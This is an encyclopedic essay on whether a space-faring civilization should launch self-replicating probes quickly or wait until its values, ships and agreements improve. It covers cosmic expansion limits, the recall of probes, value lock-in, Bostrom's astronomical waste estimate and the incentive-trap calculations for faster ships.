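# Whether to expand into space quickly or wait until values are settled

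## The choice and why a launch is hard to undo

A civilization that can settle other stars and galaxies, perhaps a later stage of our own, has to decide when to begin. That choice is a topic in the ethics of the far future and in space governance. Most writers on the subject have in mind self-replicating probes, which nobody has built yet. Such a probe would be a small automated craft that uses material at its destination to build copies of itself and then larger structures.

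A civilization with probes ready to launch can send them this year or wait a thousand years while it works out what the settlements should be for. Launching now reaches slightly more of the universe and leaves less time for a disaster or a rival to intervene. Waiting may allow wiser instructions, faster craft and a deal among the parties at home. Both choices have permanent effects, because galaxies that pass out of reach during the wait are lost for good, and probes already sent carry whatever aims their builders had at launch.

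### Why the reachable universe shrinks

Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding. Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together despite the expansion. One of these is the Local Group, which contains about 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way. Everything outside the Local Group is receding from it, and the expansion is speeding up. A distant galaxy therefore gets further away while a ship travels toward it, and if the galaxy is far enough away at launch, the ship never arrives.

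In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how far light can travel, using a map that cancels the expansion of space by fixing every galaxy at its present distance. Light now crosses one light-year of the map per year. It will cross half a light-year of the map per year once space has stretched to twice its present scale, and a quarter after the next doubling. In the standard model of cosmology, lengths will eventually double about every 12 billion years, so light will cross half as much of the map in each such period as in the one before. The total distance therefore has a limit, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never passes 2. For light that set out at the Big Bang, Ord puts the limit at 62.9 billion light-years. That light has already covered 46.4 billion of them, which leaves 16.5 billion for a signal sent today. A ship that travels at a constant fraction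 of light speed can cover the same fraction of that distance, so at half light speed it can reach only an eighth of the volume that the signal can.

The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a ship leaving now could ever reach, given its speed and the expansion of space. It is far smaller than the universe we can see. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach. Their old light still arrives here, but nothing sent today will get to them. Each year of waiting puts about three more galaxies, at the outer edge of the reachable universe, out of reach by Ord's count. The Local Group will always stay within reach, so a civilization that wants to settle only the Local Group loses no galaxies by waiting.

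All this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. The cause of the acceleration, which physicists call dark energy, is unknown, and the standard model treats its density as constant. The final results of a 20-year survey do not quite fit that model, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), and Govert Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) describes data that hint at a remote possibility of eventual collapse. The expansion is still accelerating today, Robert Lea reported in June in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026). But if dark energy keeps weakening, the acceleration could eventually stop, according to *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026). According to Ord, a weaker acceleration that never ends would still leave only a finite number of galaxies in reach, but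 if the expansion stopped accelerating and slowed for good, the limit would disappear. A late ship could then in principle reach any galaxy an early one could, and the case for haste would have to rest on time, disasters and rivals.

### What a probe does on arrival

*Eternity in six hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) gives the fullest account of the machinery. It separates the replicator, the payload that copies itself, from the rockets and other equipment that deliver it. It assumes the replicator weighs 30 grams, with a cautious upper bound of 500 tons. On reaching a galaxy, the probe brakes and lands on an asteroid or planet. The replicator sets out solar collectors, draws material from the rock and builds machinery, which builds more machinery. On the paper's assumptions, this industry could take a small planet apart and surround the star with collectors within decades.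 The collected energy would then power launches to the galaxy's other stars. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the process to an acorn turning earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns.

The number of generations of probes depends on the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg would send a probe to every reachable galaxy directly from home and have each one send craft to the stars around it, so two or three generations would cover nearly everything. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) models shorter hops, in which each new settlement sends probes to every galaxy within 60 million light-years. Of the 44,215 galaxies in its sample, 148 are close enough for the first jump. Under either plan, the builders decide once, and the later launches happen without them. The physicist Jay Olson argues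 in *Capturing the cosmos* that cheap, fallible probes would be enough, since only a few need to survive to start the expansion.

### Why nobody can call the probes back

A fast probe is hard to recall because a radio message must be sent within a limited time to reach the destination first. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would take some 25,000 years longer than light to get there, so a message sent within 25,000 years of the launch would arrive before it. At 99.99% of light speed, the margin falls to 250 years. For a star 100 light-years from home, it is about a year even at the lower speed. The message would also work only if the builders had given the probe a receiver and instructions to obey such messages, which people fleeing their government would not do.

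A pursuing ship is slower than a message and must also prevail when it arrives. It has a real chance of overtaking slow craft. Olson calculates that a probe at 51% of light speed would reach the nearest large galaxy 100,000 years before one at 50%, so a head start of a few centuries would not keep the slower probe ahead. A pursuer has no such chance against craft travelling close to the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a group fleeing towards the edge of the reachable universe could escape for ever, because by the time anyone discovered its direction, the expansion of the universe would have put it out of reach.

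Even if the pursuers arrive, they may find a settled galaxy that has already launched its own probes, and if they miss one working replicator, the copying can start again. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also assumes that nobody can profitably take a site from its occupants, because they could destroy its resources rather than give them up. He allows an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. A home civilization trying to stop an atrocity would be such an invader, so the threat of destroying resources might not deter it. Even if it ended the atrocity, though, it might never recover the galaxy's matter and energy.

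Command from home fails for a different reason. Most of the settled volume would be too far away to report back. Let D be the distance that light can still cover on the map, and suppose a ship travels at a fraction v of light speed to a settlement at distance R. Light could cover R/v during the voyage, and a message home must cover another R, so the settlement can report only if R/v + R is less than D. Ships near light speed can travel almost the whole distance D, but only settlements within half of D can report. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, so *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) concludes that seven eighths of the final volume could never send one message home. Slower ships reduce that share only because they reach less, and at half light speed about 70% of the settled volume would still be unable to report. For home's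 reply to arrive as well, R/v + 2R must be less than D, which for ships near light speed holds in only 1/27 of the volume. Home could still broadcast orders to many places it will never hear from, but without knowing what was happening there.

Nearby galaxies can exchange messages indefinitely, but with enormous delays. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if one settlement conquered another, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would have reason to leave the burden of punishment to others. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local. Any power to correct a settlement must then travel with the first probe or arrive before it, and the builders have to arrange that before the launch.

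### Mistaken values and lock-in

People who favor waiting fear that the probes will carry mistaken values, meaning aims that the civilization would reject if it had better information and thought more carefully. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can treat that rejection as evidence that the aims were wrong, and someone who thinks values are only attitudes can use the same definition, because people do drop aims by their own standards when they learn what those aims involve. For example, a civilization might fill galaxies with simulated minds it believed were happy, and discover later that they felt nothing. Or it might give no weight to some kind of creature, and later find that it could not give a reason it was willing to defend. Under this definition, two groups could each reflect well and still want different things. Neither would then have mistaken values, but each might still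 dread the other's success.

People on Earth often make mistakes of this kind and can usually repair them, but in a settled universe such mistakes could lead to lock-in, where a choice about values or institutions becomes practically impossible to reverse. Holden Karnofsky, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, argues that whoever runs the expansion might choose who governs the settlements and what values they hold, and that the result could be stable for billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would make lock-in easier because it uses only two or three generations of probes, which leaves few chances for anything to change.

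Other writers expect settlements to change. Forethought describes star systems slowly diverging from their parent civilizations through cultural evolution, and Ord thinks a civilization's values might drift so far that one could doubt whether it had survived. He leaves open whether such drift would generally be for better or worse. It might correct a founding mistake or ruin something the founders got right. The civilization at home cannot undo the launch whether a settlement keeps its instructions or abandons them, because it cannot correct the settlement in either case.

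### What waiting may lose and gain

A civilization that waits may lose galaxies, time, safety and its position against rivals, each for different reasons. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, and nobody can stop it. Waiting also loses time, even within the Local Group, where no galaxies slip away. If settlement were delayed by a thousand years, the stars there would shine unused for that long, and the lives that settlements might have supported would begin a thousand years later. Ord doubts that the wasted starlight matters much to a civilization that can draw energy from matter itself, for instance by dropping it into black holes. Whether the later start is a loss in itself is a moral question.

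Waiting is risky because a single disaster could destroy a civilization gathered in one place. Armstrong and Sandberg mention supernovas and gamma-ray bursts as threats to a civilization of a few stars, and internal war as a threat to one confined to a single galaxy. A civilization destroyed before the launch would lose its chance to reach any other galaxy, whereas the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach a few at a time. Rivals, either factions at home or an alien species, could also use the galaxies for their own goals. How bad that would be depends on how much their goals differ from the civilization's, so a civilization unsure of its own values should also be unsure how much it would lose to rivals.

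Waiting may bring better values, better ships and better agreements. The proposed long reflection is meant to improve values by giving a safe civilization a period to examine them before it takes steps such as expanding into space. This works only if people use the time that way, and a thousand years of propaganda could leave a civilization with worse values. Better ships can be faster, and so can reach some galaxies that the wait would otherwise have put out of reach.

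Agreements are harder to judge. 80,000 Hours argues that once separate groups have settled beyond Earth without common rules, it could become far more difficult for all of humanity to agree on anything, including a ban on a weapon or a pause for thought. That favours agreeing first, but the same profile warns that a serious delay can itself require more cooperation than countries and companies will give. Olson imagines a philosophy of no expansion that prevails for 1,000 years and then falls out of favour just long enough for one probe to leave. The cosmos ends up as if the philosophy had never existed. His example is decisive against the hope of keeping the universe empty by persuasion, but weaker against a temporary wait, since the people who finally launched might have learned something in the meantime. It does show that restraint works only if everyone able to build a probe keeps to it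 every year, because one successful launch is enough to end it.

### Reaching a site and developing it

So far "launch" has covered two steps that a civilization could take separately. The first is to send a probe that reaches a site, establishes itself and keeps others out. The second is to develop the site by taking planets apart, collecting the star's energy and creating inhabitants. Physics doesn't require the second step to follow at once. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would sit unobtrusively across the universe to prevent unauthorized changes, even if their makers had no wish to use the universe themselves. Olson argues that people who wanted the cosmos left lifeless would need the same device, because they would have to occupy the cosmos themselves while using as little of it as possible.

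The expansion of the universe sets a deadline for reaching a distant galaxy, but a civilization already there can take its time using it. Ord notes that delay may even help, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible might do best to wait until the universe had cooled. Some physicists have questioned that argument, and it would not persuade anyone who wants people living in those galaxies soon. Developing a galaxy is also harder to undo than reaching it, because development uses up material and creates inhabitants with interests of their own. Several proposals therefore separate the two steps, for instance by sending seed probes that hold a site and leave it undeveloped until instructions arrive.

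Claiming a site now and deciding later how to use it can still do harm. A probe that only holds a site needs the means to defend it, and its builders have to specify before launch whom it keeps out and whose orders it accepts. Other parties cannot easily tell whether a probe was sent only to hold a site or to conquer. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that one side's "reasonable defensive measure" is an aggressive attack to the other, and they expect each side, knowing this, to try to get there first.

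## Bostrom's 2003 estimate of what each second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many human lives the starlight wasted during a delay in settling space could have supported. His most cautious estimate was ten trillion lives for every second of delay. Bostrom concludes that a civilization should care far more about whether it ever settles space than about when, even though the figure seems to favor launching as soon as possible.

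### From stars to lives

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, a large collection of galaxies that includes the Local Group, and assumes it contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. A civilization might reach much more, but the larger the region, the more likely aliens are to have settled part of it first. His estimate covers resources that go to waste inside the supercluster, but not the galaxies that move out of reach during a delay.

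His larger estimate assumes that the inhabitants are minds running on computers. He uses Robert Bradbury's estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Nobody can build such a machine, but a star like the Sun would supply about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, more than 100,000 times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a mind's surroundings would add little. One star could then power 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

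The smaller estimate is for readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences. Bostrom assumes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological people, slightly more than now live on Earth, but offers no design for housing them. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already made a similar estimate by a different method in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced Ćirković's paper and an early version of Bostrom's as the first two in the same online symposium. Ćirković supposes that a civilization could have used a tenth of the energy in starlight that escapes into empty space for computing, at the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A century of the supercluster's light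 would then power about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits of processing. He divides this by 10²³ bits per person, a figure from the physicist Freeman Dyson, and gets 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century.

Bostrom considers this too speculative for a lower bound, because no known technology could come close to using the energy so well. But most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the last step. Dyson's 10²³ bits is roughly the entropy a human body gives off during one moment of consciousness, about a second, and a century contains about three billion seconds. Counted in whole lives, Ćirković's estimated loss falls to between 10³⁷ and 10³⁸ per century, slightly below Bostrom's larger estimate.

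Bostrom and Ćirković draw different lessons. Ćirković warns that too cautious an approach to settling space may already have deprived humanity of a substantial fraction of all the experiences it could have had. But his calculation gives only the absolute loss, and a huge number of lives can still be a tiny fraction of the total.

### Why the figure favours safety over speed

Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. Bostrom therefore compares delay with an existential catastrophe, which would end or drastically reduce everything that might follow. He finds that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

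Bostrom does not show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled civilization would last a billion years, every year would be equally valuable, and success is already almost certain. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point then adds 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years of settled life, in expectation. Each year of delay loses one such year, so a 10-million-year delay would cancel the gain. The tolerable delay is longer if the future is longer or if success is less likely to begin with.

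The number of lives per second appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so the result depends on the length of the delay relative to the length of the future. Bostrom's two estimates of that number differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, yet both give the same 10 million years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom slightly overstates his case when he writes that even the smallest effect on that chance outweighs any effect on timing, since a gain of one in a trillion would justify a delay of only about nine hours. The comparison also assumes that the delay increases safety, but waiting can create dangers too.

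In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord refines the comparison by asking whether a delay also postpones the end of civilization. If an outside event such as the death of the stars fixes the end, a year's delay adds a year at today's level of value and removes a year at the final level. If civilization instead destroys itself with a technology that the delay also postpones by a year, the delay removes nothing and adds a year at today's level, which is a gain as long as life today is good on balance. The loss from extinction grows with the length of the future, but the loss from delay doesn't in either case, so the longer the future could be, the more safety matters relative to speed.

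### How the conclusion changes with the ethical view

Bostrom's conclusion follows most directly from total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. He thinks many other views also lead to it, including those that value friendship, character or beauty, provided they add up value across people and do not discount the future heavily. The figure of 10 million years holds only if any discount rate is extremely small. At a rate of 1% a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify at most one year's delay.

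On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist anyway count, so the lives that a delay prevents are not a loss. If nobody alive today will live to see the settlements, extinction would deprive each existing person of the rest of a normal life, perhaps 40 years on average for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom ranks that loss alongside poverty, hunger and disease, as very important but not so important that nothing else matters.

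Bostrom adds, however, that medicine might keep some people alive long enough to benefit from settlement, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. Those people would have a stake in an early start, because any who died of old age during the wait would miss the benefits. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to balance speed against safety. The size of the stake depends on how much vast resources can improve one person's life. Extra money adds little to the lives of the rich today, but Bostrom thinks advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

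Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies this trade-off for AI that far exceeds human ability, which he expects to bring such medicine. He compares 40 remaining years of life without the AI to 1,400 years with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching the AI at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. The paper considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Even for existing people alone, the calculation is hard to accept, since the same reasoning would justify killing 97% of them for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each.

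This gives existing people a reason to want the medicine soon, but much less reason to want probes launched soon. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, a society that already had the medicine would lose about 7% of its members during a century of waiting. Those deaths count against waiting only if earlier settlement would have prevented them or improved the lives of those who died.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) imagine ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. One option doubles everyone's welfare, and another adds new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better once there are more than about seven billion of them. On the average view, doubling is always better, because no number of new people can raise the average above 1.5.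 A delay that made the settled population somewhat smaller would therefore barely matter on the average view.

The result changes if there are enough people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose 10¹⁵ others also have a welfare of 1. Adding a trillion newcomers then raises the overall average about 50 times as much as doubling the welfare of the original ten billion. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, the average view comes to agree with one that adds up how far each new life exceeds the background average. The background would have to be larger still for this to apply to Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds. Tarsney and Thomas consider that plausible, but it would require enormous numbers of beings elsewhere in the universe. If those beings were better off than the settlers, each extra settler would lower the average, and delay would be a benefit.

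On other views, each additional life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom's example is diversity, which may grow more slowly as the population rises. He argues that his conclusion holds if some significant part of value keeps growing in proportion to numbers. His preference for safety can hold even without that condition. If a hundred galaxies contained almost as much value as a billion, starting late would lose almost nothing, but extinction before the launch would still lose nearly everything that settlement could offer.

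### Whether lives that never begin are a loss

One objection to Bostrom's estimate is that the loss he counts seems to have no victim, because someone who never exists cannot miss out on anything. The philosopher Nick Beckstead answers this objection in the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014), using a case from Derek Parfit. A community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people in the bad centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Their lives are still worth living, so the choice has harmed none of them, yet it seems plain that the community should have conserved.

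Parfit's case shows that the quality of future lives can matter even when nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. It does not show that the number of lives matters, and Beckstead does not claim that it does. Someone could accept the case and still deny that a second's delay is a loss. They would have no reason to hurry the launch, but they would have a strong reason to care what the settlements will be like.

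Beckstead also argues that improving the lives of a hundred people is a hundred times as important as improving one person's life, and he extends this to astronomical numbers. A commenter on the Global Priorities Project piece objected that the reasons for multiplying in ordinary cases may not apply at that scale. Beckstead agreed that the principle might fail there, but said he would still give the extrapolation the most weight.

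### Settled, but with the wrong values

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilization with mistaken values could use its resources for something else. Bredberg (2023), in *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, argues that people thrive only in particular conditions and invent tools faster than they learn to use them wisely, so we cannot tell whether later generations will live well. That uncertainty weakens the case for speed more than the case for care. If the lives turned out to be worse than not existing, each second of delay would prevent trillions of them.

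The arithmetic behind the 10 million years applies to values as well as survival. If waiting made every year of a billion-year future 1% better, the gain would again equal 10 million years of settled life. A slight worsening of the civilization's values during the wait would do damage on the same scale, on top of the loss from the delay itself. For a total utilitarian, then, whether to launch now or in a thousand years depends almost entirely on how the wait would affect the civilization's values and its chances of survival, because the starlight wasted in the meantime hardly matters by comparison.

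Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already objected that Bostrom's reasoning supports any lasting change for the better, including small improvements in norms or institutions that later generations inherit, and not just preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom replied by email that permanent lock-in to a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that the concept works best if futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that a continuous range between them would need a more complicated calculation. Both thought the main question was whether civilizations that last long enough tend to end up close to the best possible outcome. If so, survival is nearly all that matters, but otherwise a civilization could survive, settle every galaxy within reach and still lose half the value it might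 have had, a loss that comparing delay with extinction leaves out.

Later writers stretched Bostrom's phrase to cover such losses. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers usually use the term for the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than late expansion. In 2012, for instance, Carl Shulman applied it to extinction by an asteroid, and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal applied it to extinction in general. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the wider meaning. It estimates that a decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth on average. Treating the value of the whole future as the loss from a ten-year delay therefore overstates that loss about a billion times.

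## Waiting for faster ships

In Bostrom's calculation, a delay is a loss unless it makes the civilization safer or wiser. A delay can also bring faster ships, and if speeds improve quickly enough, a crew that leaves later arrives first. Andrew Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because voyagers have a reason to stay home as long as they expect a faster ship to overtake them. Kennedy showed that the trap ends if speed grows at a steady rate, because one launch date then gives an earlier arrival than any other.

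### The wait calculation

Suppose a trip would take τ₀ years with today's best ship, and the speed of ships doubles every h years. A crew that waits t years then needs τ₀/2^(t/h) years for the trip, so the total time until arrival is

t + τ₀/2^(t/h).

At first, a year of waiting takes far more than a year off a long trip. Each further year takes off less, and the best time to leave is when another year of waiting would shorten the trip by only one year. That date is (h/ln 2) × ln(τ₀ ln 2/h) years from now, where h is the doubling time of ship speed in years and τ₀ is how many years the trip would take if it began today. The trip itself then takes h/ln 2 years, about 1.44 times the doubling time, however far away the destination is.

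Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, six light-years away. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, works through the example with a starting speed of 150 kilometres per second, at which the trip would take 12,000 years. If speed doubles every century, the formula puts the best launch about 640 years from now and the arrival about 780 years from now. A crew that left in 300 years would arrive 1,800 years from now, and one that left in 1,000 years would arrive about 1,010 years from now. Leaving somewhat later than the best date delays arrival only slightly. In a case of Kennedy's that the blog quotes, a crew that waits 690 years and travels for 100 arrives only about eight years after the earliest possible arrival.

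The growth rate behind these figures is less clear. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as recommending a launch in about 635 years and a trip of 145 years, with growth of 1.4% a year. Those times fit a speed that doubles every century, or grows by 0.7% a year. The two rates would agree if the 1.4% referred to energy, because well below light speed a ship's speed rises with the square root of its energy. If speed itself grew by 1.4% a year, the best launch would be about 370 years away.

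René Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, does read the 1.4% as growth in speed and gives Kennedy's minimum as 712 years. He argues that the true rate is much higher. A steam locomotive of 1804 moved at about one metre per second, and in 2015 the Voyager 1 probe was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second. Steady growth between those speeds works out to 4.72% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. At that rate, a trip that would take 100 years today is worth postponing by 33 years, because the travellers would then arrive 55 years from now. A trip that would take less than about 22 years is not worth postponing, because even the first year of waiting would shorten it by less than a year.

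Speed cannot keep doubling as it nears the speed of light, so Heller instead assumes that the probe's kinetic energy doubles every 7.5 years. Relativity then gives the speed as v = c√(1 − (Mc²/(Mc² + E))²), where M is the probe's mass and E its kinetic energy. For the 100-year trip, this correction shortens the best wait before launch only from 33.1 to 32.8 years. In the model, each star also has a threshold speed above which waiting longer only delays arrival. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, the threshold is 19.6% of light speed. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized sails with lasers, aims for 20%, so its builders would have no reason to delay launching a working sail to Alpha Centauri. Once such sails existed, the best wait before launching to Sirius would be 13 years, when they could reach 36% of light speed, and for the star 70 Ophiuchi it would be 25 years, when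 they could reach 57%.

### How much the growth rate matters

Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate alter the results dramatically, and one curve from a locomotive to a space probe is weak evidence for the next century. Starshot would break the pattern by reaching speeds about 150 years ahead of the trend. Kennedy thought such breakthroughs were unlikely to change the overall rate, and considered it irrational to postpone a departure in the hope of one. Lubin (2021), in *The Economics of Interstellar Flight*, points out that only some of the necessary technologies improve exponentially. The right time to start therefore depends on which technology is holding the project back.

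Both formulas also assume that progress continues while people wait. A commenter on Centauri Dreams compares this to computers, arguing that if every buyer waited for next year's machine, the sales that pay for it would stop. Progress in starships may likewise depend on people building and flying slow ones. If so, a civilization that launched nothing for six centuries would have no faster ships at the end.

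Heller's calculations go out to 1,000 light-years, but his model can be extended to other galaxies. Once a ship is close to light speed, better engines can save at most the short time by which it would arrive after a light signal. If energy doubles every 7.5 years, further waiting delays arrival once that lag falls to about five years. Builders who started at 20% of light speed would reach that point for the Andromeda galaxy after only about 110 years. Each gram of the ship would then carry as much energy as a ten-megaton bomb, and the ship would have to shed all of it to stop. Growth would almost certainly hit engineering limits long before that, but the calculation shows that fast progress shortens the wait. Waiting millions of years for better engines makes sense only if progress is very slow but continues throughout.

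### Energy needed and galaxies reached

Settlers have to stop at their target, unlike a Starshot sail, which would fly past. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, braking limits the speed. Fixed machinery such as coilguns can launch a probe without using any of the probe's own fuel, but the probe must carry whatever it needs to slow down. The most speed a rocket can lose is c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁)), where c is the speed of light, u measures how well the fuel performs, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass after. Because of the logarithm, stopping from high speed with a weak fuel takes an impractically large starting mass. To stop a 30-gram replicator from 99% of light speed, a fission rocket would need a starting mass greater than Jupiter's, while a matter-antimatter rocket would need 3.2 kilograms.

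Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each speed to a type of rocket. The table gives the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach, with enough spares that at least one should survive the dust on the way to each. The last column assumes that collectors around the Sun turn a third of its light into power, and that half of that power reaches the probes.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached | Energy (joules) | Time to collect it |
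|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tons | 4.0 | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tons | 7.6 | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |

Going from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies the probes can reach by about 36. It takes less than five times the energy because the antimatter probes are much lighter, even though the plan sends 40 of them to each galaxy instead of two. With replicators of 500 tons instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take between about 900 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their assumptions are least clearly cautious for fission, where they suppose a rocket could use 90% of the available energy.

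Ord's rule is that a ship's reach is proportional to its speed, so ships at half light speed would get about 8 billion light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes get only half as far because they coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord's rule applies to a ship that maintains its speed, either by continuous thrust or by stopping to launch again. Slow coasting craft lose a larger share of their reach than fast ones, so the reach of a coasting craft grows more than proportionally with its launch speed.

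These figures support taking as long as necessary to improve the ships, then traveling as fast as possible. Most reachable galaxies are billions of light-years away, and Ord calculates that even ships at light speed would need about 30 billion years to reach half of them. Greater speed saves time over the whole journey, so it can outweigh the head start gained by leaving early.

### How small the yearly loss is

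Light can still cover a distance of 16.5 billion light-years, and that distance shrinks by about one light-year per year. The reachable volume depends on the cube of the distance, so it shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by one part in 5.5 billion a year. This fraction doesn't depend on the number of galaxies, so writers who disagree about that number still get similar fractions.

Ord's estimated loss of three galaxies a year is out of a total of about 20 billion. He uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years, which gives 17.5 billion galaxies within reach, and rounds up because the density is so uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, at less than half that density. By their count, the loss is slightly more than one galaxy a year out of the six or seven billion that light could reach. Even as a share of the 4.13 billion galaxies that their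 fastest probes could settle, one galaxy a year is about one part in four billion.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry gives a rough estimate of a billionth for the loss from a decade's delay. That is one part in ten billion a year, within a factor of two of Ord's figure. Bostrom's comparison assumes a billion-year future, which implies a loss of one part in a billion a year. This is several times Ord's figure because it measures the lost use of every settled galaxy for a year, while Ord counts the galaxies that nobody will ever reach. The choice among these figures makes little practical difference, because even at a billionth a year, a thousand-year wait loses a millionth of the total.

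Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Waiting 50 million years would put about 1% out of reach, a billion years about 20%, and 10 billion years about 80%. These proportions are almost the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of light speed, although a slower civilization can reach fewer galaxies to begin with. Below 2%, the result depends on which galaxies happen to be nearby, and below about 0.2%, a ship may not be able to leave the Milky Way.

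Ord thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilization does in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. He gives the same threshold for speed, but a smaller gain would be enough. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so ships faster by one part in 16.5 billion would make up for the volume lost in a year's wait. If a million-year wait made ships 0.1% faster, the extra speed would add about 0.3% to the reachable volume, while the delay would lose about 0.02%.

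### Where the faster ship overtakes

Averages over the whole reachable universe hide the fact that an early ship still gets to nearby places first. Suppose a slow ship leaves at speed v₁ and a fast one leaves T years later at speed v₂, with both speeds given as fractions of light speed. The slow ship reaches a distance x after x/v₁ years and the fast one after T + x/v₂ years. Setting the two equal gives the distance at which the fast ship catches up:

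x = v₁v₂T/(v₂ − v₁).

If a slow ship travels at 95% of light speed and leaves a million years before a fast ship travelling at 99%, the fast ship catches up after 0.95 × 0.99 × 1,000,000/0.04 light-years, or about 23.5 million. At Ord's average density, a sphere of that radius would contain about 50 galaxies. The Milky Way's neighbourhood is more crowded than average, but the sphere is still only about three billionths of the volume that the fast ship can reach. If the slow ship left only 1,000 years earlier, the fast ship would catch up after about 23,500 light-years, which is less than the radius of the Milky Way.

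If the difference in speed is smaller, the late ship overtakes the early one farther out. If a million years of research raised the speed only from 99% to 99.1% of the speed of light, the early ship would stay ahead for about 980 million light-years, but more than 99.9% of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance, and the late ship would get there first. Waiting for such a gain therefore makes sense for someone who cares about the total number of galaxies, but not for someone who wants a particular nearby galaxy or who expects rivals to claim the nearest galaxies and block the way out.

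The formula also assumes that the early fleet never gets better engines. That is true of probes already coasting towards distant galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. But a fleet that travelled in shorter hops could receive the new design by radio and build it at the next stop. In the example of 95% and 99%, a design sent after a million years would reach the early fleet about 19 million light-years out. If the fleet could then switch to the new engines at once, it would leave that point roughly 190,000 years ahead of the fast ships from home, which would never overtake it. This would work only if the early settlements could build the new engines quickly and were willing to follow instructions from home.

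### When waiting for speed stops paying

Early settlement might speed up research by providing more matter, energy and minds for it. This is a reason to settle nearby stars with slow ships and send fast ones later, perhaps from the new settlements. Other galaxies are too far away to help much. Settlers sent to Andromeda could not return any results for at least five million years, and a civilization that spent those years on research at home would lose only about 0.1% of the reachable galaxies.

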